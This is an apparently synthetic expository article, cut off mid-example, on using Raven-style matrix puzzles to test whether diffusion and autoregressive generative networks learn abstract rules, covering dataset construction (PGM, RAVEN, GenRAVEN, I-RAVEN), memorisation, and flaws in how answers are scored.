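# Raven-style matrices as a test of whether generative neural networks learn abstract rules

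## Raven's matrices and the question they put to a generative network

Raven's Progressive Matrices are non-verbal reasoning tests that the British psychologist John C. Raven began to develop in the 1930s. Each puzzle shows a pattern of simple geometric pictures with one piece missing, and the test-taker has to find the missing piece. Artificial intelligence researchers have adopted the format because a computer program can generate the hidden pattern and then check whether an answer follows it. They use it to test generative neural networks, which train on examples and then produce new data of the same kind, because with photographs or prose it is very hard to tell whether such a network has learned the rule behind its examples or only their appearance.

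The matrix below has nine cells, called panels, and the last one is missing.

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | one black triangle | three white triangles | two grey triangles |
| Row 2 | four grey circles | one black circle | two grey circles |
| Row 3 | two white squares | five black squares | ? |

Suppose the sizes and positions of the objects also vary without any pattern. In the first row the number of objects goes one, three, two and the colour goes black, white, grey, and the second row repeats neither sequence. Only shape stays constant within each row, with triangles throughout the first and circles throughout the second. So the missing panel must contain only squares. They can be any number and colour, so four grey squares would be as correct as one white square.

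A panel's attributes are shape, size, colour, number and position. A rule applies a relation, such as "stays the same along the row", to an attribute, such as shape. The eight panels shown are called the context panels.

### Where the test comes from

Raven made the first version of the test while studying with Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, for research into how far heredity and environment account for intellectual disability. The two described it in print in 1936. The research involved testing parents and children of all ages in homes, schools and workplaces. Full-length intelligence tests took hours, some of the people could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions (Yang and Kunda, 2023, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*). Raven's test avoided these problems by using pictures that needed little explanation.

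Raven had studied with Charles Spearman, who noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general factor, *g*. Spearman thought *g* had two components, eductive ability (making sense of something confusing) and reproductive ability (recalling what one has already learned). Raven wrote the matrices to measure the first and a vocabulary test to measure the second. Researchers now draw much the same distinction when they ask whether a generative network has worked out a rule or is reproducing stored material.

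The standard set, from 1938, has 60 items of rising difficulty. A coloured version for young children and an advanced version followed in 1947. The advanced version began as a wartime test for selecting British officers. Psychologists use the tests in clinics, recruitment and research, and scores on them correlate unusually well with scores on other intelligence tests. A network's score may not mean the same thing as a person's.

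In 1990 the psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell analysed the advanced version and sorted its rules, which run along the rows, into five types. In the list that Yang and Kunda give, they are:

- constant in a row: a value stays the same across the three panels, though it may differ from row to row;
- quantitative pairwise progression: a value rises or falls by a regular step from each panel to the next;
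- figure addition or subtraction: the third panel is the first two laid over each other, or the first with the second taken away;
- distribution of three values: every row contains the same three values, in any order;
- distribution of two values: a value turns up in two panels of the row and is absent from the other.

The last of these is equivalent to the logical operation XOR. If every element appears in exactly two panels of a row or in none, the third panel contains whatever appears in one of the first two but not in both. Laying two figures over each other is likewise equivalent to OR. Computer-generated puzzle sets have mostly kept these families of rules, with small changes. *RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019), for instance, folded the two-value type into the three-value type by counting "nothing there" as a third value. It also added ordinary arithmetic on quantities such as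 the number of objects. Procedurally Generated Matrices (2018) had already added AND, where the third panel contains only what the first two share.

### From choosing an answer to making one

Raven's test is multiple choice, with six or eight candidates under each puzzle, and most early work on neural networks kept that format. Critics have objected that it lets a network pick the right candidate from superficial visual cues instead of the rule. *Relational Abstractions for Spatial Reasoning with Diffusion Models* (Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) describes a move in response towards making networks produce the answer themselves, which leaves them no candidates to compare or eliminate.

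People use both strategies on the test. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, therefore built a simplified puzzle in both forms, and regarded generation as the stronger test. That seems right, but their results suggest that a network can learn the rule and still fail to generate the answer because it can't draw the shapes. In one variant, the component that draws the answer never trained on some of the shapes. None of their networks could generate correct answers with those shapes, but one design still picked the right answer out of four almost every time.

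Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, avoided this problem by encoding panels as numbers instead of drawing them. Each panel has nine positions, and three integers give the shape, size and colour of the object at each position. If a position is empty, all three are −1. A complete matrix has 81 positions, or 243 numbers, and one of 40 rules governs all three rows.

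The same paper sets out the idea behind the generative version of the test. Call a whole matrix X, and imagine a probability distribution p(X) that gives some probability to every matrix that obeys a rule and none to any other. Learning the rules then means learning p(X). Solving a puzzle means drawing the ninth panel from the conditional distribution, given the other eight:

p(x₉ | x₁, …, x₈) = p(x₁, …, x₈, x₉) / Σ p(x₁, …, x₈, x)

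where the sum runs over every possible last panel x. In words: take all the rule-obeying matrices that begin with these eight panels, and pick one in proportion to its probability. For the matrix in the table, all the probability falls on panels that contain only squares.

This framing yields two tasks. In generation from scratch, the network samples a whole matrix, and in panel completion, it samples the last panel given the context panels. In principle, the joint distribution p(X) determines the conditional distribution needed for panel completion. A trained network may still be much better at one task than the other, because they place different demands on how it samples.

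### Two kinds of generator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise to each example, from a slight amount to enough to obscure it, and the network learns to estimate the clean original by minimising the average of ‖D(x + σz, σ) − x‖², where x is a training example, z is random noise, σ is the amount of noise and D is the network's estimate. To generate a new sample, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. All parts of the sample form together, and each can still change in response to the others. Wang and colleagues (2024) treated each matrix as a 9-by-9 image whose three channels were shape, size and colour, let the values vary continuously, and rounded them to whole numbers at the end. To complete a matrix, the sampler has to steer the eight context panels to their known values while it generates the ninth, and the practical methods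 for doing this are approximations.

An autoregressive model produces a sample one element at a time. Any distribution can be written as a chain, p(X) = p(e₁) p(e₂ | e₁) p(e₃ | e₁, e₂) …, where e₁, e₂ and so on are the elements in a fixed order, and the model is trained to predict each element from those before it. Language models do this with pieces of words. Wang and colleagues (2024) did it with the 81 positions of the matrix, panel by panel, so that the nine positions of the missing panel came last. To complete that panel, the network receives the first 72 positions and samples the remaining nine, using the same predictions it was trained to make. It cannot revise an element it has already sampled, so an error in the first row stays there and all later elements are conditioned on it.

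### Why examples do not fix the rule

Each position in these matrices is either empty or holds an object with one of seven shapes, ten sizes and ten colours, which makes 701 possibilities. The 81 positions therefore allow roughly 3 × 10²³⁰ arrays, most of which obey no rule. The usual training set had 4,000 matrices per rule, and many distributions fit a sample that small. One might contain every matrix with constant shape, another only those whose panels combine number and colour in ways that occurred in training, and a third only the training matrices themselves. Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that what a learner, human or machine, takes from the examples depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in leaning towards some patterns over others.

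The distribution that contains only the training matrices minimises the training error. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that in diffusion, the best possible denoiser for a finite set of examples, run with a good sampler, returns those examples and is hardly more useful than a database of them. Maillard and Goldt (2026) point out in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* that classifiers often do well on new cases even after their training error has dropped to almost nothing, whereas for a generator zero training error typically means copying. A generator that makes anything new has therefore fallen short of its training objective, and what matters is how its output differs from the training matrices.

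According to Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, when the noise is low, training constrains the denoiser only in a small region around the examples, and outside that region the network's own biases largely determine the output. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, could predict individual outputs of purely convolutional networks from two such biases: each pixel depends only on its neighbourhood, and the network treats every part of the image alike. These biases are enough to make new pictures out of familiar patches, but they would not be enough to complete a matrix, because its rule links panels at opposite ends of a row.

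The result also depends on when training stops. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion models on images of 36 black or white cells, split into groups, with an even number of black cells in every group. With 4,096 examples and groups of three, the outputs began to obey the rule after about 10,000 training steps. Copying began at around 460,000 steps, according to the formula they fitted. In between, the network made images that were both correct and new. Larger groups delayed learning of the rule but didn't change when copying began, so with groups of nine or more the network didn't learn the rule within a million steps and beat chance only by copying. More data delayed copying, and the network learned the rule for groups of six with 4,096 examples but not with 2,048. Autoregressive models went through the same two stages faster. Even-or-odd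 rules are closely related to XOR, and Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that XOR rules in Raven-style matrices are hard for diffusion models for the same reason.

A test of whether a generative network has learned a matrix's rule has to check the rule itself. Agreement between two models can be measured without knowing the rule, but it is not enough. In an earlier experiment, two diffusion models trained on separate sets of face photographs turned the same noise into nearly the same face when they had enough data, as if both had found the true distribution. However, Maillard and Goldt proved for simple linear generators that two models can agree almost perfectly while both miss the main hidden factor in the data, and they saw the same gap in experiments with convolutional networks. In a matrix the hidden factor is the rule, so two models could agree without having learned it.

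### What would count as learning an abstract rule

The weakest requirement is that the network produce or complete new instances, meaning matrices that were absent from its training set but whose rules and values all appeared there. A search of the training set can rule out plain copying if it also checks single rows, since a new matrix can consist of three old rows.

A stricter test applies the same rule to new values, such as shapes that never appeared in the training puzzles. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a two-row matrix and the distribution-of-three relation, in which a first row of a diamond, a triangle and a circle requires the same three shapes in the second. They had 100 possible fillers for the cells and withheld 0, 50, 85, 95 or 97 of them from the training puzzles. In the version that used abstract codes for the fillers, a standard recurrent network was nearly perfect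 on new arrangements of familiar fillers but fell to chance when 95 were withheld. A network with separate memories for roles and their fillers stayed nearly perfect even with 97 withheld, after only 36 training puzzles. The part that encoded and decoded the fillers had already been trained on all 100, outside the puzzle. Success on new instances is therefore very weak evidence that a network can apply the rule to new values.

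Another test is whether a network can apply a familiar rule to a new attribute. A person who has understood "constant" can apply it to colour after meeting it only in shape. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, tested this by keeping 5 of 40 rules out of training. For example, a network might train on constant number and on OR applied to shape, and then be tested on constant shape. This is less demanding than a test on an attribute the network has never met, because only the pairing is new. Their networks had to judge which of two rows followed the same rule as a sample row. Wang and colleagues (2024) had already used the same design with generative networks, holding out 5 of their 40 rules.

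This last requirement, however, is hard to reconcile with training a generator to learn a distribution. If no training matrix applies the "constant" rule to shape, a network that faithfully reproduces the training distribution should not generate such matrices from scratch, so their absence doesn't prove that it failed to learn "constant". Panel completion is a fairer test because the context panels show the new rule. But those eight panels have probability zero under the training distribution, so the conditional probability of the missing panel is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and the network's biases determine what it draws.

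## How a program builds the puzzles

Raven designed his matrices by hand, and his tests contain only about a hundred of them, far too few to train a neural network, so the networks train on puzzles that a program generates. An answer to one of these puzzles is correct if it fits the rule that the program used to build the matrix. In a hand-made puzzle, someone can find a reason for almost any candidate answer. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) observes that the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification.

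This doesn't even need a computer. In 1986 the psychologists Hornke and Habon wrote out a procedure with a fixed list of options at each step and hired university students to carry it out, which produced 648 matrices. Yang and Kunda follow the line from there to a 2015 generator by Ke Wang and Zhendong Su, who stated in formal logic what it means for a matrix to have a rule. Slightly simplified, there is an attribute α and a relation R such that

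R(α(xᵢ₁), α(xᵢ₂), α(xᵢ₃)) holds for every row i = 1, 2, 3

where xᵢⱼ is panel j of row i and α(x) is the value of the attribute in that panel.

### One matrix from start to finish

Wang and colleagues built the GenRAVEN dataset to compare diffusion and autoregressive models. It is the easiest dataset to follow because each matrix has only one rule. The matrix below is an illustration made by following the dataset's published steps.

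**The program chooses an attribute and a relation.** The ten relations are constant, progression by +1, +2, −1 or −2, addition, subtraction, XOR, OR and AND. Applied to shape, size, colour, number and position, they would give 50 rules. GenRAVEN has 40. Shang and colleagues reach the same total in a closely related dataset by treating number and position as one attribute, because fixing the positions of the objects also fixes how many there are. For this matrix, the attribute is size and the relation is addition, so the size in the third panel is the sum of the sizes in the first two.

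The program then draws values that satisfy the rule. Sizes are coded from 0 to 9. Under constant, progression and arithmetic rules, all objects in a panel share one value, so each row needs three numbers. If the rule is addition, the rows could be (1, 3, 4), (4, 2, 6) and (2, 3, 5). The program also has to keep the values within range. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), a later set of matrices written as numbers, does this for a rising progression by drawing the last value first and working backwards. With ten values and steps of +2, the last value must be between 4 and 9. Logical relations work on sets of values. Under XOR on shape, if the first panel has circles and triangles and the second has triangles and squares, the third must have the shapes that appear in only one of them, circles and squares.

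The program then picks the remaining attributes: the number of objects in each panel and their positions, shapes and colours. No rule governs these attributes, so their values carry no information about the answer.

The program also checks for accidental second rules. Suppose it put two objects in the first panel of the first row, one in the second and three in the third. Since 2 + 1 = 3, the row would follow addition on number as well as on size, so the program would discard the ungoverned values and draw again. Such accidents are common when attributes have few possible values. If an ungoverned attribute takes a value between 0 and 9 in each panel, 133 of the 1,000 possible sequences satisfy a constant, progression or arithmetic rule by chance. With 1,000 possible values, the share is about one in a thousand, and Camposampiero and colleagues argue that accidental rules are then too rare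 to matter.

A collision can also happen within the governed attribute. For example, the sizes 1, 2, 3 fit both a progression by +1 and a sum (1 + 2 = 3). The published steps for GenRAVEN include a check only on the other attributes, but the program must also exclude these sequences for each row to have exactly one rule.

Here is the finished matrix. The nine places in each panel are numbered 1 to 9 in reading order. Each entry gives a place and then the shape, size and colour of the object there.

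| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1: (2, 1, 7)<br>5: (0, 1, 2) | 9: (4, 3, 5) | 3: (6, 4, 0)<br>5: (2, 4, 5) |
| Row 2 | 4: (3, 4, 1) | 2: (3, 2, 9)<br>4: (5, 2, 1)<br>8: (1, 2, 4) | 6: (0, 6, 8)<br>7: (3, 6, 3) |
| Row 3 | 2: (5, 2, 6)<br>7: (1, 2, 0) | 3: (1, 3, 6)<br>5: (4, 3, 2) | 5: (6, 5, 9) |

**Render or encode.** A program that makes pictures would now draw these objects. GenRAVEN keeps the numbers, as a 3×9×9 array with separate layers for shape, size and colour. The top three lines of the size layer, which cover the first row of panels, look like this (−1 marks an empty place):

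```
 1 -1 -1  |  -1 -1 -1  |  -1 -1  4
-1  1 -1  |  -1 -1 -1  |  -1  4 -1
-1 -1 -1  |  -1 -1  3  |  -1 -1 -1
```

Wang and colleagues' program generated 1.2 million rows for each rule, then joined them at random in groups of three to make 400,000 matrices per rule. From these, they drew training sets of 400, 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 matrices per rule.

### Why two panels never settle the rule

Wang and colleagues designed GenRAVEN so that the first two panels of a row always leave its rule open. This works because different kinds of relation can begin in the same way. A progression fixes each panel from the one before it. Arithmetic and logical relations take two independently chosen panels and combine them into a third. The definitions that Shang and colleagues give allow, for example, these endings:

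| First two panels | Possible third panels |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 (constant), 2 (addition), 0 (subtraction) |
| 0, 1 | 2 (progression by +1), 1 (addition) |
| {0}, {0, 1} | {0} (AND), {0, 1} (OR), {1} (XOR) |

In the worked matrix, the third row begins with sizes 2 and 3. The missing size could be 4, if sizes rise by one, or 5, if they add up. Each of these panels has two objects, which fits either constant number or addition on number. Their shapes and colours overlap, so AND, OR and XOR are also possible for each of those attributes. At least ten of the 40 rules therefore fit the third row, and a solver needs the complete rows above to tell that the rule is addition on size.

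If the first two panels of the third row allowed only one answer, a network might never need the first two rows. For example, if the only rules for size were constant and progression, a third row starting with sizes 2 and 3 could end only in 4, and a network could complete it perfectly while ignoring the other six panels.

Because the program joins rows at random, the sizes 1, 3, 4 in the first row don't affect the sizes in the third, so a solver can carry over only the rule. In principle, one complete row is enough to work out the rule, since each row follows only one. The other complete row in a GenRAVEN matrix is a second example of the same rule.

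### PGM and RAVEN

Barrett and colleagues' dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), defines each puzzle by a set of triples, each made of a relation, an object type and an attribute. For example, the triple [progression, shape, colour] means that the grey level of the shapes rises along a row or column. The relations are progression, XOR, OR, AND and "consistent union", PGM's name for the distribution of three values. The object types are shapes, which sit in a three-by-three grid inside the panel, and lines, which run across the whole panel behind or over the shapes.

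Some combinations don't make sense. For example, vertical lines, diagonals and diamonds have no natural order, so Barrett and colleagues ruled out progression on line type. This and similar exclusions leave 20 triples for shapes and nine for lines. The program picks between one and four of these 29 triples for each matrix, but it never pairs a number triple with a position triple, because a rule on one restricts the other. It then chooses values for the attributes the rules govern, fills in the rest and renders the pixels. More rules do not always make a puzzle harder. The best network in the paper did worse with three triples than with four, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that a fourth rule adds evidence for the answer as well as something to work out.

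RAVEN has more varied panels. Zhang and colleagues describe each panel as a tree that runs from the whole scene through its components and their layouts to single objects. In practice, the program uses seven fixed layouts: one object in the centre, a two-by-two grid, a three-by-three grid, one object beside another, one object above another, one object inside another, and a two-by-two grid inside a larger object. In layouts with two components, each component has its own rules.

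Camposampiero and colleagues define RAVEN's four relations as constant, progression, arithmetic and distribute-three. Distribute-three is close to PGM's consistent union, but the program shifts the three values one place to the left or right from each row to the next, so they also recur down the columns. A solver can find the missing value by checking which of the three is not yet in the last row. In GenRAVEN, values never carry over between rows.

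| | PGM | RAVEN | GenRAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | progression, XOR, OR, AND, consistent union | constant, progression, arithmetic, distribute-three | constant, progression, arithmetic, XOR, OR, AND |
| Rules in a matrix | one to four | one each for shape, size, colour, and number or position, in every component | one |
| Direction | rows or columns | rows | rows |
| Other attributes | one fixed value throughout, or random values | orientation and uniformity vary | random values |
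| Panel | picture | picture | 27 integers |

PGM has 1.4 million puzzles and RAVEN has 10,000 for each layout, according to *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025). Both sets are multiple-choice, and researchers later found that the way RAVEN's program generates wrong answers gives away the right one.

### Numbers instead of pictures

A network that fails on a picture puzzle may not have learned the rule, or it may be unable to distinguish the features that the rule governs. Barrett and colleagues designed the Wild Relation Network to compare panels in pairs. It solved 80.1% of single-rule puzzles when the rule governed the number of shapes, but only 26.4% when it governed their size, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They suspect that the network had trouble telling similar sizes apart. In the pictures that Shang and colleagues made, objects are between 20 and 40 pixels high, in ten even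 steps, so neighbouring sizes differ by about two pixels.

Integers remove this difficulty. The network receives the size code 3 directly and can't mistake it for a 4. It also doesn't have to work out where one object ends and another begins, or that size and colour are different properties, because the encoding already separates them. Success on GenRAVEN is therefore evidence about how well a network handles rules, but little evidence about whether it could find the same rules in an image.

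The codes also permit rules that nobody could see in the pictures. Size codes 1 and 3 add up to 4, but objects with those three codes would be roughly 22, 27 and 29 pixels tall in Shang and colleagues' pictures. Similarly, if the shape codes follow the order circle, triangle, square, pentagon, starting at 0, then a triangle plus a square makes a pentagon. GenRAVEN's procedure includes arithmetic on shape, but I-RAVEN-X leaves it out. Shang and colleagues included it when training their networks, but their puzzles for people used arithmetic only on the number of objects.

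The encoding gives the two kinds of generator different information. The diffusion models in Wang and colleagues' study treat the codes as quantities, so they start with the information that 4 lies between 3 and 5. This should help with progressions and sums, but it also places an empty cell, coded as −1, next to shape 0, although the two have nothing in common. The autoregressive models look up each code in a table of learned vectors and must learn any ordering from the data. A difference in scores between the two kinds could partly reflect how they handle the codes, as well as whether they refine all parts together or produce them in sequence.

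### Noise from ungoverned attributes

When no rule governs an attribute, the program can hold it at one value or let it vary. PGM comes in both forms. If every ungoverned attribute stays fixed, a solver can look for whatever changes and copy the rest of the answer from any panel. If ungoverned attributes vary, they become distracting, because the solver has to find the one regular sequence among several irregular ones. Barrett and colleagues' network scored 78.3% without distracting attributes and 62.6% with them. Yang and Kunda report that distracting attributes also made the matrices from Wang and Su's generator much harder for university students.

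RAVEN has less of this noise because only orientation and uniformity (whether the objects in a panel look alike) vary without a rule. GenRAVEN has a lot, since only one attribute in each matrix follows a rule. A network trained on GenRAVEN has to learn to identify that attribute and ignore the others, even though those others followed rules in many of its training examples.

### How many panels would be correct

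Attributes that no rule governs also increase the number of right answers. A matrix's solution space is the set of all panels that would correctly complete it. In RAVEN this set is small because rules cover shape, size, colour and either number or position. Orientation can still vary, as can the objects' positions in a grid if the rule covers only their number.

In GenRAVEN the solution space is enormous. For the worked matrix, every object in the missing panel must have size 5. Each of the nine places can be empty or hold one of 7 × 10 = 70 combinations of shape and colour. Leaving out the completely empty panel, that makes

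71⁹ − 1 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁶

correct panels. There are 701⁹ ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ panels altogether, so only about one in 900 million would do. That makes the puzzle sound nearly impossible to guess. But a network that had merely learned to give all objects in a panel the same size, and picked that size at random, would be right one time in ten.

The number of correct panels also depends heavily on the rule. There are 9 × 700 = 6,300 if the rule requires exactly one object, and 700⁹, or about 4 × 10²⁵, if it requires nine. In both cases the solver has to get a single number right, so the count of correct panels is a poor guide to difficulty.

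A puzzle can have more than one correct answer. This doesn't show in a multiple-choice test, because the program offers one candidate that fits and several that don't, but it matters when a network generates its own answer. Wang and colleagues therefore count a completed panel as correct if it lets the same rule hold in all three rows, whether or not it matches the original.

This makes the solution space slightly larger than the set of panels the program could have produced. Suppose a network puts two objects of size 5 in the missing panel. The third row then has two objects in every panel, so it follows constant number as well as addition on size. The program would have rejected that row, but the answer is still correct because addition on size is the only rule that holds in every row. A generator that faithfully reproduced its training distribution would still not produce that answer.

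### Rules and visual effects that are missing

Yang and Kunda consider the datasets made for artificial intelligence far less flexible and diverse than what human test designers produce. Some of the gaps are in the rules. GenRAVEN lacks the distribute-three rule, which Raven's advanced test uses. None of the three datasets uses rotation as a rule. RAVEN rotates its objects only as noise, and GenRAVEN has no code for orientation.

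Generators built for testing people can combine rules in other ways. In IMak, a 2018 program by Blum and Holling, a figure might turn by 45 degrees from left to right and by 90 degrees from top to bottom, so the missing figure in a two-by-two matrix has turned by 135 degrees. The solver has to combine the change along the row with the change down the column. RAVEN and GenRAVEN have rules along rows only, and PGM applies each triple along either the rows or the columns. IMak also lets one change depend on another, as when a dot travels along a bent line while the line itself moves. Yang and Kunda describe such dependence as very rare in PGM and RAVEN, and GenRAVEN excludes it because each matrix has only one rule.

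Program-built puzzles also lack some of the visual difficulty of puzzles designed for people. The easiest items in Raven's standard set show one continuous pattern with a piece cut out, and solving them mostly requires seeing how the pattern continues. In harder items, designers overlay figures, fuse them into one outline or distort them, so the solver first has to work out what the parts are. They can also arrange the elements so that people tend to match the wrong ones between panels. PGM overlays shapes and lines, but the rules for the two are independent. GenRAVEN gives every object its own place and its own three numbers, so the solver never has to work out what the parts are.

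Psychologists disagree about how much these visual effects contribute to difficulty. When Hornke and Habon tested people on their 648 matrices, the type of rule, its direction and the way elements were combined in a panel together explained about 40% of the differences in difficulty. Some later studies found perceptual organisation important, while others, including work by Carpenter and colleagues, put more weight on the number and type of rules. If the visual side matters a great deal, a network working on integers does not face much of what makes a Raven matrix hard for a person.

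## How answers are scored, chosen or generated

The program that builds a multiple-choice matrix records which of the eight candidates is correct, so answers are easy to check. It also generates the seven wrong candidates, called distractors, and these can make the puzzle solvable without the matrix, as happened with RAVEN.

### How RAVEN's distractors gave away the answer

RAVEN's program made each distractor by changing one attribute of the correct panel, so that a solver would have to find every rule to be sure of the answer. A solver that has missed the colour rule, for example, can't choose between the correct panel and a distractor that differs from it only in colour. But this method also makes the correct panel the one most similar to the other candidates.

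The answer set below follows the counts in an example that Shi, Li and Xue (2024) give in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning*.

| Candidate | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hexagon | medium | black |
| B | pentagon | medium | white |
| C | hexagon | small | white |
| D | hexagon | medium | light grey |
| E | hexagon | medium | white |
| F | hexagon | large | white |
| G | hexagon | medium | dark grey |
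| H | hexagon | medium | grey |

Seven candidates are hexagons, six are medium-sized and four are white. No other shape, size or colour appears more than once. A solver can therefore work out from the candidates alone, without seeing the matrix, that the answer must be E, the medium white hexagon.

The trick works on almost any answer set built this way. Each candidate has the correct value of an attribute unless the program changed that attribute when creating the candidate. Each wrong value can appear only once, since two distractors with the same change would be identical. So the correct value is the most common one unless all seven distractors change the same attribute.

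Yang and Kunda report that two research groups independently had networks choose answers to RAVEN puzzles from the answer sets alone, without the matrices. Accuracy ranged from just over 70% to more than 90%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and some networks scored higher than they did with the whole puzzle. A high score on the original RAVEN is therefore weak evidence that a network has inferred any rules.

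### Two repaired versions

Both groups kept RAVEN's matrices and generated new answer sets. One version, I-RAVEN (Impartial-RAVEN), uses a procedure called an attribute bisection tree. The program chooses three attributes and one wrong value for each. It starts with the correct panel and makes a copy with the first attribute changed. It then copies both panels with the second attribute changed, and copies all four with the third changed. The resulting eight candidates contain every combination of the right and wrong values.

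Camposampiero and colleagues print an I-RAVEN puzzle in which three numbers describe the single object in each panel. The table follows each number along the row, from the first panel to the third:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 6, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Row 2 | 4, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Row 3 | 6, 4, ? | 1, 1, ? | 7, 7, ? |

The candidates are (3, 2, 7), (7, 1, 5), (7, 2, 5), (7, 2, 7), (7, 1, 7), (3, 1, 7), (3, 2, 5) and (3, 1, 5).

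The first number takes the values 3, 4 and 6 in every row, so the missing one is 3. The other two numbers stay constant along the row, which makes the answer (3, 1, 7). Counting how often each value appears among the candidates doesn't help, because four start with 3 and four with 7, and the other two numbers split just as evenly. No candidate is more central than the rest either, because each differs from exactly three others in only one attribute.

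IMak, the 2018 program for testing people, had already used a similar idea, building its answer sets for three-rule puzzles from 2 × 2 × 2 combinations. It also offered "no correct answer" and "I don't know" as options, to encourage people to work out the answer instead of eliminating candidates.

A balanced set makes partial knowledge more valuable. In I-RAVEN, a solver halves the number of candidates with each of the three altered attributes it gets right, so one that gets two right and guesses the third scores 50%. In the RAVEN set above, a solver that has worked out only shape and size has five candidates left and scores 20%. A score of 50% on I-RAVEN could therefore come from a network that finds all the rules half the time, or from one that always misses the same rule.

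In RAVEN-FAIR, the other repaired version, the program starts each answer set with the correct panel. It then repeatedly picks a random panel from the set, changes one random attribute and adds the result, until there are eight panels. A distractor can therefore be an altered copy of another distractor. When the researchers retrained two networks on the answer sets alone, accuracy fell below 20% for both repaired versions. Yang and Kunda consider a score slightly above the chance rate of 12.5% reasonable, since distractors have to resemble the answer to be useful.

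They also point out a remaining weakness in RAVEN-FAIR. The correct panel is in the set from the start, so it has more chances to be copied. If every pick is equally likely, it is directly linked to an average of 2.6 other candidates, compared with an average of 1.75 across all candidates. Over many puzzles, a network could learn to favour the candidate with the most links. The clue is weak, though, because the first distractor has as many links as the answer on average.

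### Drawing a panel and picking the nearest candidate

A network that has to produce its own panel can't use these shortcuts when it answers. However, many solvers described as generative are still scored using the answer set. The tester finds the candidate most similar to the panel the network produced and counts it as the network's answer.

Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020), in *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, built an early model that draws the missing panel without access to the candidates. Shi and colleagues later tested this model on RAVEN and I-RAVEN, choosing the candidate in three different ways:

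| Candidate chosen | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| smallest difference in pixels | 12.0% | 24.1% |
| smallest difference in the network's internal representation | 13.8% | 27.4% |
| highest panel score | 32.7% | 41.7% |

Guessing among eight candidates gives an accuracy of 12.5%. On RAVEN, the same model's accuracy is therefore either no better than guessing or more than two and a half times as high, depending on the scoring method. The panel score appears to come from a part of the network that learned to rate candidates against the context panels. If so, the best result in the table depends little on the panel the model drew.

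Scores also tend to be higher on I-RAVEN, even though it uses the same matrices. Shi and colleagues explain that its distractors are less similar to the correct answer, so an imperfect drawing is more likely to be closest to the right candidate. The hexagon example shows how large this effect can be. If a network draws a panel at random from two shapes, three sizes and five colours, there are 30 possibilities. If it draws a medium grey hexagon, candidate H is an exact match. Every possible mistake in one attribute also appears in a distractor, so the correct candidate is nearest only when the drawing is exactly right, which happens one time in 30, or 3.3%.

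So 12.5% is the wrong baseline for nearest-candidate scoring on RAVEN, since a network that draws at random can score well below it. Some trained models also did, including the same group's earlier model, from *Raven's Progressive Matrices Completion with Latent Gaussian Process Priors* (2021), which scored 6.4% on RAVEN and 16.3% on I-RAVEN. Shi and colleagues trained it once, on RAVEN's matrices without the candidates, and tested it on both versions, so the difference in scores came from the distractors.

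They also asked networks to fill in panels at other places in the matrix. RAVEN has no answer sets for those places, so they used the missing panels of other, randomly chosen matrices as distractors. Such panels usually differ from the answer in several attributes, so a rough drawing may be enough to pick out the right one. High accuracy is easier to reach on that test than with RAVEN's own distractors, even if the number of candidates is the same.

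Pekar and colleagues had scored their model differently, by replacing the correct answer with the generated panel and having other networks, trained to solve multiple-choice puzzles, choose among the eight options. On PGM, the most accurate of these networks, MRNet, chose the generated panel 65.4% of the time. When the correct answer was in the set instead, MRNet chose it 93.3% of the time, but only 80.6% when that answer had first passed through the generative model's encoder and decoder. By that measure, picture quality accounted for nearly half of the gap between 65.4% and 93.3%.

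The weakness of this method is that the other seven candidates are all wrong, so a judge may pick the generated panel because it is the least bad or because it looks different. When Pekar and colleagues inserted random images from their decoder, the three judges chose them between 21.5% and 29.6% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. On RAVEN-FAIR, MRNet chose random images only 8.9% of the time.

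Three trained human participants chose the true answer in 72.2% of the puzzles that offered it and the generated panel in 63.3% of those that offered one, though each participant saw only 30 puzzles of each kind. In a larger study, 22 people compared generated panels with the true answers only on the attribute that the rule governed. They judged 70.1% of the generated panels correct, compared with 6.4% of randomly picked candidates. This is better evidence than the judges' choices because it ignores the attributes that no rule governs.

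### One reference panel and many correct ones

Most other scoring methods compare the whole drawing with the reference panel, which is the panel the program originally made. This fails when a puzzle has several correct answers. Shi and colleagues give an example from RAVEN's two-by-two layout, in which any panel with two pentagons of the right size is correct. The pentagons can be placed in the four positions in six ways, and their colours and rotations can vary freely.

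The worked GenRAVEN matrix, whose rule is addition on size, makes the problem easy to measure. The third row starts with sizes 2 and 3, so any panel in which every object has size 5 is correct. The reference panel has one object, at place 5, with shape 6, size 5 and colour 9. Compare two possible completions:

- One object at place 5 with shape 6, size 4 and colour 9. This is wrong, because 2 + 3 isn't 4. Only one of the panel's 27 numbers differs from the reference, by 1, so the total squared difference is 1.
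- One object at place 8 with shape 0, size 5 and colour 3. This is correct. But place 5 is now empty, which contributes 7² + 6² + 10² = 185, and place 8 is now full, which contributes 1² + 6² + 4² = 53. The total is 238.

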